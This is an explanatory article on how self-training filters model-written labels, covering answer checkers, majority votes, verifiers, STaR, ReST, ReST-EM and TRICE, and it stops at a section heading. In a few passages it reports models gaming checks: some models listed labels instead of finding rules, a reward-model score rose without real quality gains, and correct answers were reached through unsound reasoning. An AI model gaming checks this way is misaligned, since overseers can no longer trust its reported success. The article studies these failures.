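# How self-training filters out bad self-generated labels: answer checks, majority votes, verifiers and consistency tests

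## How models train on their own labels, and how a filter is scored

In self-training, a machine-learning model learns from examples it labelled itself. A language model writes answers to a set of problems, a filter removes the answers that look wrong, and the developers train the model on the rest. Developers do this mostly because human labelling is slow and expensive, and people may not be able to label problems near the limit of human expertise at all. But some of the model's answers are wrong, and a model trained on wrong answers learns to give them.

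A *self-label* is an answer written by a model and then used as a training target. It may include the *rationale*, the written reasoning that leads to the final answer. A *gold label* is a reference answer from outside the model. A *filter* is any rule that accepts or rejects self-labels before training. A *round* is one cycle of writing self-labels, filtering them and training on the ones that pass.

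Training models on their own labels is older than language models. In image classification, researchers had a classifier label new pictures, then trained it on the labels it gave a high probability, a method called pseudo-labelling. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to the assumption that the boundary between two classes should run where few examples lie, so a confident prediction is probably correct.

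### One round, and the version with harder problems

A round starts with unlabeled problems. The current model answers each problem, usually several times, since random sampling yields different answers. The filter accepts some of these answers. The developers train a model on those, normally mixed with whatever gold data they began with, and the resulting model writes the answers for the next round.

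Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, ran this loop on a task where a language model turns a one-paragraph brief into a complete project for Godot, a video-game engine. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 111 gold projects. The model then wrote eight candidates for each training brief, and the filter kept those that the engine could launch without an error. The researchers added these to the gold projects, retrained from the original base model and repeated the cycle. The three rounds contributed 67, 123 and 186 model-written projects. On types of game the model never trained on, the share of candidates that launched rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, 30.9% and then 42.2%.

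The problems in that experiment stayed the same, but a more ambitious version makes them slightly harder each round. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) builds on the earlier methods STaR and ReST, and describes a procedure that applies well beyond the paper's arithmetic and maze tasks. The developers train a first model on gold data up to some level of difficulty. In each round, they raise the maximum difficulty slightly, have the latest model label new problems between the old maximum and the new one, and add these labels to the training pool for the next model. The scheme depends on models being able to answer problems just beyond their training with some accuracy. There is no gold data above the first maximum, so an uncaught error at one level becomes training data for the next.

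A model's own uncertainty can replace an outside measure of difficulty such as the number of digits. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) orders problems by this uncertainty and returns to the uncertain ones after each round of training.

Some evidence suggests that training on easy problems first helps. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model that trained on logic puzzles with two or three characters and then on puzzles with four or five reached 44.8% average accuracy, compared with 41.2% for random mixing and 31.0% for the untrained base model. The suggested reason is that easy problems make the filter less noisy in the early stages. But the easy-first order also did better when the filter was an oracle, which has no noise, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

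### What the filter has to go on

When gold labels exist, as for textbook exercises with printed answers, the filter can be an *answer checker*, which compares the model's final answer with the key. Self-labels still add information, because the key usually has only the answer and the model supplies the rationale.

In other cases nobody has the answer, but a machine can test a proposed one. For example, a program can check whether a filled-in Sudoku obeys the rules. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, graded Sudoku and a standard logic problem this way because both may have several valid solutions. Tests can check program code, and a proof checker can check a formal proof. An output can pass a test and still fail at something the test doesn't cover. A Godot project, for instance, may launch but be the wrong game. After the third round, 42.2 of every 100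 candidates launched, but a separate judge found that only 14.4 both launched and implemented their brief.

For a great many questions there is neither a key nor a test. What remains is evidence from models and from the surface of the text:

- a *majority vote*, which takes the most frequent final answer among several samples as the label;
- consistency checks, which rephrase the question or the prompt and look for a stable answer;
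- a *learned verifier*, a model trained or prompted to judge whether an answer or a step is correct;
- rules on length or format, and thresholds on the model's confidence.

All of these also work where an answer key or a test exists, but filters that rely on a key or a test can't be used without one. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey the same range of signals and warn that feedback is more vulnerable to correlated errors when it relies less on independent evidence.

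### Four numbers for any filter

Four measures describe the performance of any filter. *Yield* is the share of generated samples that the filter keeps. *Precision* is the share of kept samples that are correct. The *true acceptance rate*, T, is the share of correct samples that the filter keeps, and the *false acceptance rate*, F, is the share of wrong samples that it keeps.

Let p be the share of correct samples before filtering. The filter keeps a fraction T of these and a fraction F of the others, so

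yield = pT + (1 − p)F

precision = pT / yield

The wrong samples that remain make up (1 − p)F of the original pool. Dividing correct by wrong gives the odds of correctness among the kept samples:

pT / ((1 − p)F) = p / (1 − p) × T / F

The first factor on the right is the odds before filtering. Whatever those odds are, a filter multiplies the odds of correctness by T/F. This is just Bayes' rule, but *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) builds a theory of checking on it.

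*VisionFoundry* (2026), a project that generates synthetic images to train vision models, audited 140 of its generated samples. These are not self-labels, but the same rule applies. Of the 140 samples, 109 were correct and 31 were wrong. The filter kept 99 of the correct ones and 1 of the wrong ones, so T was 90.8% and F was 3.2%. The odds that a sample was correct rose from about 3.5 to 99, a factor of 28. The yield was 71.4%.

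Most of that result comes from a generator that was right 78% of the time. Take a filter of similar quality, with T = 0.9 and F = 0.05, so that T/F = 18, and let the problems get harder:

| Correct before filtering (p) | Odds before | Odds after | Precision | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 22 | 95.7% | 51.8% |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 7.7 | 88.5% | 30.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.95 | 48.6% | 9.3% |
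| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.18 | 15.4% | 5.9% |

At p = 0.30, about one kept sample in nine is wrong. At p = 0.05, slightly more than half of the samples the same filter keeps are wrong. It still keeps 90% of correct samples and only 5% of wrong ones, but it now receives nineteen wrong samples for every correct one. To get back to 88.5% precision at p = 0.05 with T unchanged, F would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

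In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured the same effect with a program that looks for economic announcements in price data. They ran it on three sets of dates and checked the results against official calendars. Precision was 100% on the set where every date had a real announcement, 91% where 82% of dates had one, and 18.3% where about a tenth did. Someone who had tested the program on only the first two sets would have expected about 95% on the third.

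That mistake is easy to make in self-training. Gold labels are most plentiful for easy problems, where the model is mostly right, so there are few wrong samples on which to measure F. Even in the *VisionFoundry* audit, the estimate of F rests on one accepted error out of 31. On hard problems, developers cannot count the wrong labels they kept, because they would have removed any they could identify.

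Averaging over mixed problems also hides the damage. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models one imperfect verifier that handles both easy and hard tasks. With the numbers above, suppose half the samples are for easy problems with p = 0.55 and half are for hard ones with p = 0.05. The average p is 0.30, and the pooled precision is 88.5%, as in the table. But the hard half supplies only 15% of the kept samples, and most of those are wrong. The next round is meant to build on the hard problems, so the pooled precision is nearly useless for deciding whether to continue.

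So far T and F have stayed fixed while p changed, but in practice they change too. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 language models as verifiers of each other's answers. They found that T falls as problems get harder, often because the verifier works out its own solution for comparison and gets it wrong. F showed no clear trend with difficulty, but it rose steeply with the strength of the model that wrote the answers. One verifier accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one, whose mistakes were more coherent and harder to spot. If T were 0.9 in both cases, T/F would drop from 2.8 to 1.1, and filtering would barely raise the share of correct answers. The study compared different models, not successive rounds of one model, but a successful round also makes the model stronger at writing answers,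 so some of the effect probably remains.

Low precision can hurt training more than low yield. In a programming experiment in the Godot study, Zhou and colleagues always trained on 1,300 self-written solutions and varied how many were correct. Accuracy on new problems rose by 7.39 percentage points when all the solutions were correct, 3.59 points when half were, and 1.89 points when a quarter were. Discarding three quarters of the correct candidates changed the result by only 0.03 points, provided that enough remained to fill the quota. This fits the formulas, in which a lower T reduces yield but doesn't affect precision when F is zero. The result does not apply to every kind of training. Under a reinforcement-learning method, which also learns from rejected samples, false rejections pushed the model away from solutions that had in fact passed.

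### Independent errors and shared errors

Multiplying the odds by T/F once requires only the two rates. Multiplying by T/F again for a second check also requires that its mistakes be independent of the first check's, so that a wrong sample that passed the first check is no more likely than any other wrong sample to pass the second. With p = 0.05 and the filter from the table, adding a second filter with the same rates and independent errors would raise precision from 48.6% to 94.5%, at a yield of 4.3%. Running the same fixed program twice would leave precision at 48.6%, because the second run accepts exactly the samples that the first accepted.

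Asking a language model to judge the same answer again falls somewhere between, since its verdict can vary from call to call. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) treats repeated verifier calls on one candidate as dependent and gives each candidate its own chance of passing. A wrong answer that looks right to the verifier will tend to look right on every call.

Repeated rounds of training run into the same problem. In a simplified case where each new model is correct exactly as often as its training data and errors are independent in every round, accuracy would climb from 5% to 48.6% and then to 94.5%. But training also teaches the model the wrong answers that passed the filter. If its new mistakes are mostly copies of those, the filter accepts them again, F on the new samples approaches 1, and accuracy stalls at about half. Raising the difficulty at the same time makes this worse, because p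 falls with each increase.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for linear regression, which fits a linear equation to noisy data. The verifier has a slightly wrong estimate of the true equation and accepts data points that lie close enough to that estimate. One round of filtering and refitting can help, because discarding outliers reduces random error. Over many rounds, however, the fitted equation converges to the verifier's estimate instead of the true equation. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the endpoint. The proof covers only this simple setting, but the paper's experiments with a handwritten-digit generator and a small language model showed a similar pattern.

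Samples can also share the same errors, and a filter that relies on agreement can miss them. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models predict how individual voters would vote. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and five runs represented the worst-served group no better than one. Different models can share errors too. When several models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

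Aksu quantifies how little extra votes can add when voters' errors are correlated. If any two of n voters have errors with correlation γ, their vote share varies as much as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At γ = 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Correlation alone only slows convergence, and a large vote still reaches the right answer on every problem where each voter is right more than half the time. But on yes-or-no problems where a shared misconception makes each voter right less than half the time, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

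The model that writes the answers and the model that judges them can also share errors. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models and found that, among the post-trained ones, better problem solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Filtering improved precision least when a model judged its own answers and most when it judged answers from another family.

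## Keeping only samples that reach a known answer: STaR, ReST and rejection sampling

When every training problem has a gold label, an answer checker can serve as the filter. If the key is right and the checker reads answers properly, it keeps every correct final answer and no wrong ones, so T is 1, F is 0 and yield equals p. Precision is 100% however hard the problems are. The developers gain rationales, which the key lacks, but the filter doesn't check them, so it also keeps bad arguments that happen to end in the right answer.

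This filter yields few training examples for hard problems. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a single attempt will probably leave nothing to train on. Easy problems can fill the training set with near-copies of solutions the model can already produce. Much of the work on this filter since 2022 has gone into getting more examples from hard problems and fewer from easy ones.

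### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, described a loop that many later methods build on. The name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. The loop needs a pretrained language model, a large set of problems with final answers, and a handful of worked examples that include rationales. One round runs as follows:

1. The developers put the worked examples in front of each problem (a *few-shot prompt*), and the current model writes a rationale and a final answer. It decodes greedily, always picking the most probable next word, so each problem gets one attempt.
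2. The filter keeps the attempt if the final answer matches the gold label.
3. For each failed problem, the developers add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again. The filter keeps the new rationale if it ends in the right answer. Zelikman and colleagues call this step *rationalization*.
4. The developers delete the hint from these examples, so that each reads as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
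5. They fine-tune the original pretrained model, not the latest one, on everything kept in this round. The result writes the answers for the next round.

The loop stops when accuracy levels off. Restarting from the original model each round is meant to prevent overfitting. It also keeps a bad rationale from an early round from affecting later rounds unless the model keeps writing similar ones. Rationalization was added because the plain loop gets no training signal from problems the model fails, so it stops improving once the model solves no new ones.

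In the arithmetic experiment, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, learned to add two numbers of one to five digits. Its rationales were column additions written out with carries. Even with worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums. One round with rationalization raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model got 89.5% of all sums right. A baseline trained on 10,000 sums without rationales reached 76.3%.

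Without rationalization, the model did badly on n-digit sums until it did well on sums of n − 1 digits. The filter produced this easy-to-hard order because only lengths that the model could sometimes solve supplied training examples. With rationalization, the model learned several lengths at once. When the researchers later added longer sums, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never trained on, although training became less stable.

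The other two tests used CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps:

| GPT-J, trained or prompted with | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt with rationales, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on final answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
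| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% accuracy of a GPT-3 model that was about 30 times larger and fine-tuned on final answers. Rationalization increased the share of training questions covered by the last training set from 69.7% to 86.7%. Half of that increase came from questions the model answered with a hint, and the other half from questions it had learned to answer without one.

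The benefit of rationalization depends on whether the fine-tuning texts include the worked examples. The scores in the table come from runs that included them, where rationalization added 3.7 points. When Zelikman and colleagues left them out, rationalization raised accuracy from 60.9% to 69.9%, a gain of 9.0 points. They also ran each version until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result, which probably inflates all the STaR scores slightly.

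On GSM8K, rationalization made almost no difference. Hinted answers covered just 0.5% of the training problems, and the 0.6-point gain amounts to about eight of the 1,319 test problems. The version with rationalization had also trained for ten more rounds. Each round took much more compute by then, since the number of training steps per round had grown from 40 to 7,912 before the researchers capped it.

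STaR seemed to improve the rationales as well as the answers. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and they were 30% more likely to prefer the one written after training. But the loop works only if the model can already do better than chance. It failed to start with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic.

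An alternative to giving the model a hint is to let it try a problem several times. This requires a higher *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and got worse models. The random attempts produced more correct answers, but too many of them followed from incorrect reasoning, and on arithmetic the written working became nonsense. Later researchers got much better results from the same idea.

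### Many attempts per problem

*Rejection sampling* means drawing several samples per problem and keeping only those that pass a test. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied it to GSM8K in a single round. They first fine-tuned several LLaMA models on the 7,473 human-written training solutions. Each model then wrote 100 solutions per training problem at a temperature of 0.7.

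The filter removed solutions that had a wrong final answer or in which a program found a calculation error. From the rest, it kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Solutions containing 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 counted as distinct, because the researchers wanted the model to learn that the order doesn't matter. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on both the human solutions and the kept ones.

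| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA2 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA2 13B | LLaMA 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions per 100 samples | 53.3 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 71.6 | 88.7 |
| Distinct solutions per problem | 5.25 | 5.19 | 5.26 | 5.29 | 2.78 |
| Accuracy, human solutions only | 35.9% | 41.6% | 43.0% | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| Accuracy, with self-labels added | 41.7% | 47.5% | 49.1% | 54.8% | 54.5% |

The 33-billion-parameter model passed the answer check most often, but training on the samples that passed did not improve it. It had largely memorized the training problems and kept writing the same few solutions. Not counting the human-written solution, it added fewer than two distinct solutions per problem, while each of the smaller models added more than four. A high pass rate can therefore mean that the samples contain little to learn. Keeping all the duplicates gave about the same accuracy as removing them,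 but training took much longer.

The 33-billion-parameter model could still learn from other models' solutions. Yuan and colleagues pooled the solutions from all five models, which gave 13.65 distinct solutions per problem, and training on the pool raised the 33-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 57.9%. The pool was nearly as diverse without that model's own solutions. Training the smallest model on pooled solutions from the four smaller models raised its accuracy to 49.3%, compared with 41.7% from its own samples alone.

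Extra samples from a single model bring diminishing returns. Increasing the number of samples per problem from 3 to 100 raised LLaMA 7B's distinct solutions per problem from an average of 1.44 to 5.25. A grade-school problem can be solved in only a limited number of ways, and sampling more solutions doesn't add new problems.

### ReST and a rising threshold

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar loop to translation. A sentence has many acceptable translations, so comparing samples with an answer key makes little sense. ReST instead filtered them with a *reward model*, a learned scorer that rates each translation. The method resembles those that use an answer key, but a learned score is weaker evidence than a match with a known answer.

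ReST has two nested loops. In the *grow* step, the current model writes many translations of each source sentence, and the developers add these to the human ones. In the *improve* step, they keep every translation that scores above a threshold and fine-tune the model on those. They then raise the threshold and fine-tune again, continuing from the latest model at a lower learning rate. The thresholds came from the series 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 is the best score. Each higher threshold leaves a better but smaller training set. Several improve steps share one grow step because generating the samples takes the most compute.

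For German-to-English translation, the average reward, rescaled to 0–100, rose from 70.9 for the supervised model to 77.8 after one grow step and four improve steps. A second grow step with three improve steps raised it to 83.1. Human raters also preferred every ReST version to the supervised model, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model and rated one grow step best. The second grow step therefore raised the reward without a matching gain in quality, as one would expect if the model was learning the reward model's mistakes.

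### ReST-EM

Raising the threshold has no effect when samples are scored only as right or wrong, because any threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same samples. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified ReST for this case and called the result ReST-EM. They tested it with Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH, a set of competition problems with an answer key, and on the introductory part of APPS, a set of programming exercises with test cases. The training sets contained 7,500 MATH problems and 2,342 APPS exercises.

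In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions per MATH problem or 64 per APPS problem. The filter kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on these solutions, without any human ones. They also tried continuing from the latest model, as ReST does. Both did about equally well on APPS, but starting from the original model gave much better results on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

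On MATH, accuracy rose by 5.94 percentage points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.34 for the largest. Most of the gain came in the first round. The largest model reached about 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, only the first round helped, and a second lowered accuracy on both APPS and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would be worse on APPS because it has fewer problems.

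The later rounds on MATH may still have helped. When the researchers instead drew three times as many samples from the original model and trained once, accuracy was 40.3%, slightly lower than after two or three rounds. The difference is small, and they could not afford to repeat the runs. In another experiment, training on 4,000 problems gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which suggests that chance alone can shift these scores a little.

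Singh and colleagues also found that training on model-written solutions gave higher accuracy than training on human ones. They compared the two on the roughly 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once, using one solution per problem. They guess that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write anyway. The comparison leaves out the problems that the model never solved, for which only human solutions could be used.

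### The rationale as a hidden variable

The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for *expectation-maximization*, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. In this setting, the missing part is the rationale. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, spell this out. Let x be the problem, y the gold label and z a rationale, and let c(z, y) be 1 if the rationale ends in the gold label and 0 if it does not. The model's chance of answering correctly is the total probability of all rationales that get there:

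p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) c(z, y), summed over all rationales z

The training data contain x and y but not z. Expectation-maximization alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current model to work out which hidden values are likely given the known answer, and the M-step refits the model to them. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a rationale given the answer is

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) c(z, y) / p(y | x)

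This is the model's own distribution over rationales, with those that reach a wrong answer removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. Sampling rationales and discarding the wrong ones leaves samples from exactly this distribution. The filter therefore performs the E-step, and fine-tuning on the remaining samples is the M-step.

Suppose a model solves a problem by a sound method 30% of the time, reaches the right answer by a fluke 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. After filtering, 75% of the kept rationales are sound and 25% are flukes. A model that reproduced this mixture perfectly would always answer correctly, but a quarter of its rationales would still be unsound. Another round would not change the mixture, because the answer check accepts both kinds of rationale.

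With exact fitting and unlimited samples, a round of expectation-maximization cannot lower the likelihood of the correct answers to the training problems. This guarantee does not extend to new problems, and ReST-EM's test performance on APPS fell in the second round.

Rationalization is a shortcut when p(y | x) is tiny, because a hint lets the model quickly produce a correct rationale that might otherwise take thousands of attempts. But the hinted model draws from a different distribution, and the answer check does not correct for that. Singh and colleagues left rationalization out because, in their preliminary tests, it produced many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning.

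Phan and colleagues found an extreme case while testing another method, which trained a separate model to write rationales when given the answer. That model learned to write almost the same rationale as it would have without the answer, and then to add the correct answer at the end.

### How this compares with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces samples, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes its parameters to raise the average reward. The *policy gradient* is the direction of change that raises the average fastest. For a sample s with reward r, it is

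gradient of the average reward = average of r × ∇ log p(s | x)

where ∇ log p(s | x) is the direction that makes the sample more probable. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong samples drop out of the average. What remains is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on the correct samples would push the model. Zelikman and colleagues drew this connection for STaR, and Gulcehre and colleagues drew a similar one for ReST. It holds exactly only at the start of fine-tuning, while the model is still the one that wrote the samples.

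The policy gradient raises p(y | x), while expectation-maximization raises its logarithm, so the two weight problems differently. Since ∇p = p × ∇ log p, the policy gradient multiplies each problem's contribution by the model's current chance of solving it. Keeping every correct sample has the same effect. With 32 attempts per problem, a problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies about 29 training examples, and one it solves 10% of the time supplies about three. ReST-EM's cap of ten reduces this imbalance from nine to one to about three to one. Phan and colleagues argue that weighting problems by the current chance of success makes STaR neglect those the model cannot yet solve.

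Fine-tuning also reuses old samples. A standard policy-gradient method draws new samples after each update or small group of updates. STaR and ReST-EM draw one large batch and take many training steps on it, often with several passes over the same samples, called *epochs*. This is simpler and more efficient with a large model, because sampling and training can run as separate jobs. But as training changes the model, the samples become less representative of what it would now write.

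Phan and colleagues tested STaR on 27 reasoning tasks, most with only 150 training examples. By the end of training, the model could reproduce its stored rationales almost word for word, so it was likely to write the same ones again in the next round. STaR averaged 62.0% across the tasks, below the 70.4% from training on final answers without rationales. STaR had scored higher than answer-only training on CommonsenseQA, which has 9,741 training questions.

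TRICE stores one rationale per problem. Whenever a problem comes up in training, the current model writes a new rationale, which replaces the stored one if its answer is correct. If the new attempt fails, the model trains on the stored rationale, so a hard problem stays in the training data once the model has solved it. By the end of training, TRICE had a correct rationale for 98.8% of the training problems across the 27 tasks, compared with 91.6% for STaR.

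Filtering and reinforcement learning can also differ in how they treat wrong samples. A plain policy gradient with a 0/1 reward ignores them, as the filter does, but reinforcement-learning methods commonly subtract a baseline from each reward, typically a value close to the average reward. If the model is right 90% of the time and the baseline is 0.9, a correct sample gets a weight of 0.1 and a wrong one gets −0.9, which pushes the model away from the wrong sample. When the samples come from the current model, subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged and can make the updates much less noisy.

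Fine-tuning on accepted samples has no such penalty, which explains why false rejections in the Godot study harmed reinforcement learning but barely affected fine-tuning. The penalty can help when the labels are reliable. TRICE reached 72.8% on the 27 tasks with a similar correction and 67.8% without it.

It is less clear that the more elaborate method, TRICE, beats plain rejection sampling. Phan and colleagues compared TRICE with a version of rejection sampling that drew four new samples per problem at each step, on a quarter as many problems, so that both used the same amount of compute. TRICE scored higher on the 27 tasks, 72.8% to 64.6%. On GSM8K, rejection sampling scored 77.9%, compared with 74.7% for the corresponding version of TRICE and 77.7% for its best version. Phan and colleagues write in their discussion that TRICE outperforms rejection sampling on both, but their results support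 this only for the 27 tasks. All these comparisons involved training a short prompt rather than all of the model's parameters, so the results may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning.

### Later use

The scores above are for models from 2021 to 2023 and are a poor guide to what current models can do, but researchers still use the procedure. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) restates STaR's objective and proposes using the same cycle of sampling and verification to teach models broader reasoning strategies. The 2026 Godot project largely followed ReST-EM but kept its gold projects in the training set.

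Developers often apply the same filter to samples from a different model than the one being trained, so the labels are not self-generated. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning as widely used for mathematics. In the standard form it describes, a stronger teacher model, such as GPT-4, writes perhaps ten solutions per problem. The developers discard the solutions whose answers don't match the gold label and train a smaller model on the rest.

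Singh and colleagues had already found that a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the largest model's accepted solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. A teacher can thus supply solutions to problems that the student would have failed on every attempt, but it doesn't help with problems that lack a gold label.

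## What answer checkers and test suites wrongly accept and reject

With an answer key and a perfect checker, T is 1 and F is 0. Real checkers do worse because they have to find the final answer in the model's text and decide whether it means the same as the gold label, and they can get either step wrong.

### Inside a checker

A checker for mathematics extracts the final answer, usually from a box that the model is instructed to put around it. It then normalizes the answer by removing spaces, units and formatting commands, and tests whether the result is equivalent to the gold label by comparing the two strings, passing both to an algebra program or using a language model to judge. For code, the checker runs the program on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones.

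*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four mathematics checkers by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection was an error. Some checkers don't look for a box, and acceptance of boxed answers ranged from 0% to 75.1%. With its default settings, the widely used Math-Verify library could accept an expression but reject the same one followed by a full stop. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures.

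A checker that compares strings rejected 25.4% of correct answers rewritten from fractions to decimals or the reverse, such as 0.5 for 1/2. A checker built on an algebra program could not parse sets or unreduced fractions, so it returned no verdict on them. It also allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000 when comparing numbers, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or larger, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

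Language models handle unusual answer formats better than rule-based checkers but accept more wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), cites a test on 500 competition problems in which a language model checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

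Unit tests are unreliable when they cover too little. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) trains a model to repair software and has it write tests for the repairs. Some of these tests passed the developers' own check but left too much untested to judge a repair reliably.

Overall, the four mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were meant to handle. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. These figures don't estimate T for a real model, because models don't write every variant equally often.

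An answer checker that compares answers perfectly can still accept wrong ones and reject right ones if its answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked 600 training problems that ask for a database query and had to correct 372 of them.

### Correct answers that checkers reject

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured T, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, for rule-based checkers on answers written by language models. It used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, and these agreed closely with human verdicts. For a strong reasoning model, more than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but T averaged only 86%. T fell to 78% on the hardest of the four mathematics datasets and below 60% on general science questions. It was also lower on answers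 from stronger models, partly because they solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

Another common statistic can make checkers look worse than they are. For *TinyV* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and asked two language models to grade them again. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. But 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time and a checker rejects all its wrong answers and 14% of its correct ones, about 36% of the rejected answers will be correct.

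Wrong rejections cluster on certain problems. Xu and colleagues found that the most common causes were answers containing ordinary words and differences in formatting or notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. If the checker cannot match the form of the gold label, the filter may discard every correct answer to that problem. Early in one training run on hard problems, the checker rejected all eight attempts on 50% of the problems, while the language-model graders rejected all eight on only 35%. Sampling more answers helps little on such problems if the model keeps writing them in the same form.

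### Right answers reached by luck or bad reasoning

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of five-option questions and guesses on the rest. One guess in five is right, so lucky guesses make up 8% of all attempts. The checker accepts 68% of attempts, and 8/68, or 11.8%, of those are lucky guesses. If the model knows only 20% of the answers, 44% of the accepted attempts are lucky guesses.

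Repeated sampling can increase the share of lucky guesses. If the model tries each question ten times, guessing afresh each time when it doesn't know the answer, it will guess correctly at least once on 89% of the questions it doesn't know. If one correct sample is then kept per question, 37% of the kept samples will be lucky guesses, because guessed questions count nearly as much as known ones.

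Guesses succeed less often when answers are open-ended, but bad reasoning can still lead to the right number. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives examples from a model trained only on final answers. In one, the model finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, but its final answer is correct because the question asks for the absolute value. In another, it goes through several confused steps and then simply writes down the correct answer, x = 1003.

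The best-documented rates of flawed reasoning behind correct answers come from an older model. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports that researchers read solutions to competition problems that reached the right answer and judged the reasoning wrong or incomplete in about 8% of them overall and 30% at the hardest level. For problems where the majority vote failed but only one of 256 samples reached the right answer, the paper estimates that about 30% of those correct samples had flawed reasoning. Rejection sampling relies on such rare successes to get training data from hard problems.

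More recent rates are hard to compare because researchers define flawed reasoning differently. The human graders in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) could ignore small slips that did not affect the answer. The auditing model in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) is instructed to flag any invalid or unsupported step.

Training on final answers can also make shortcuts more common. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where the model should find a general rule, but the checker tests only the labels that the rule assigns to the given examples. After training with this checker, some models just listed the labels, one of them on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

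### Programs that pass thin test suites

The usual rule for code accepts a program only if it passes every test. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) states that a good suite under this rule must pass correct programs and fail plausible wrong ones.

Many test suites accept wrong programs. MBPP is a set of basic Python exercises, and according to Gupta and Joshi, its original tests accepted 15.3% of an untrained model's programs that a larger suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger suite had errors too. Another study searched for wrong repairs that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. That figure doesn't measure how often a model would produce such a repair when it isn't looking for one.

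### What independent errors do to training

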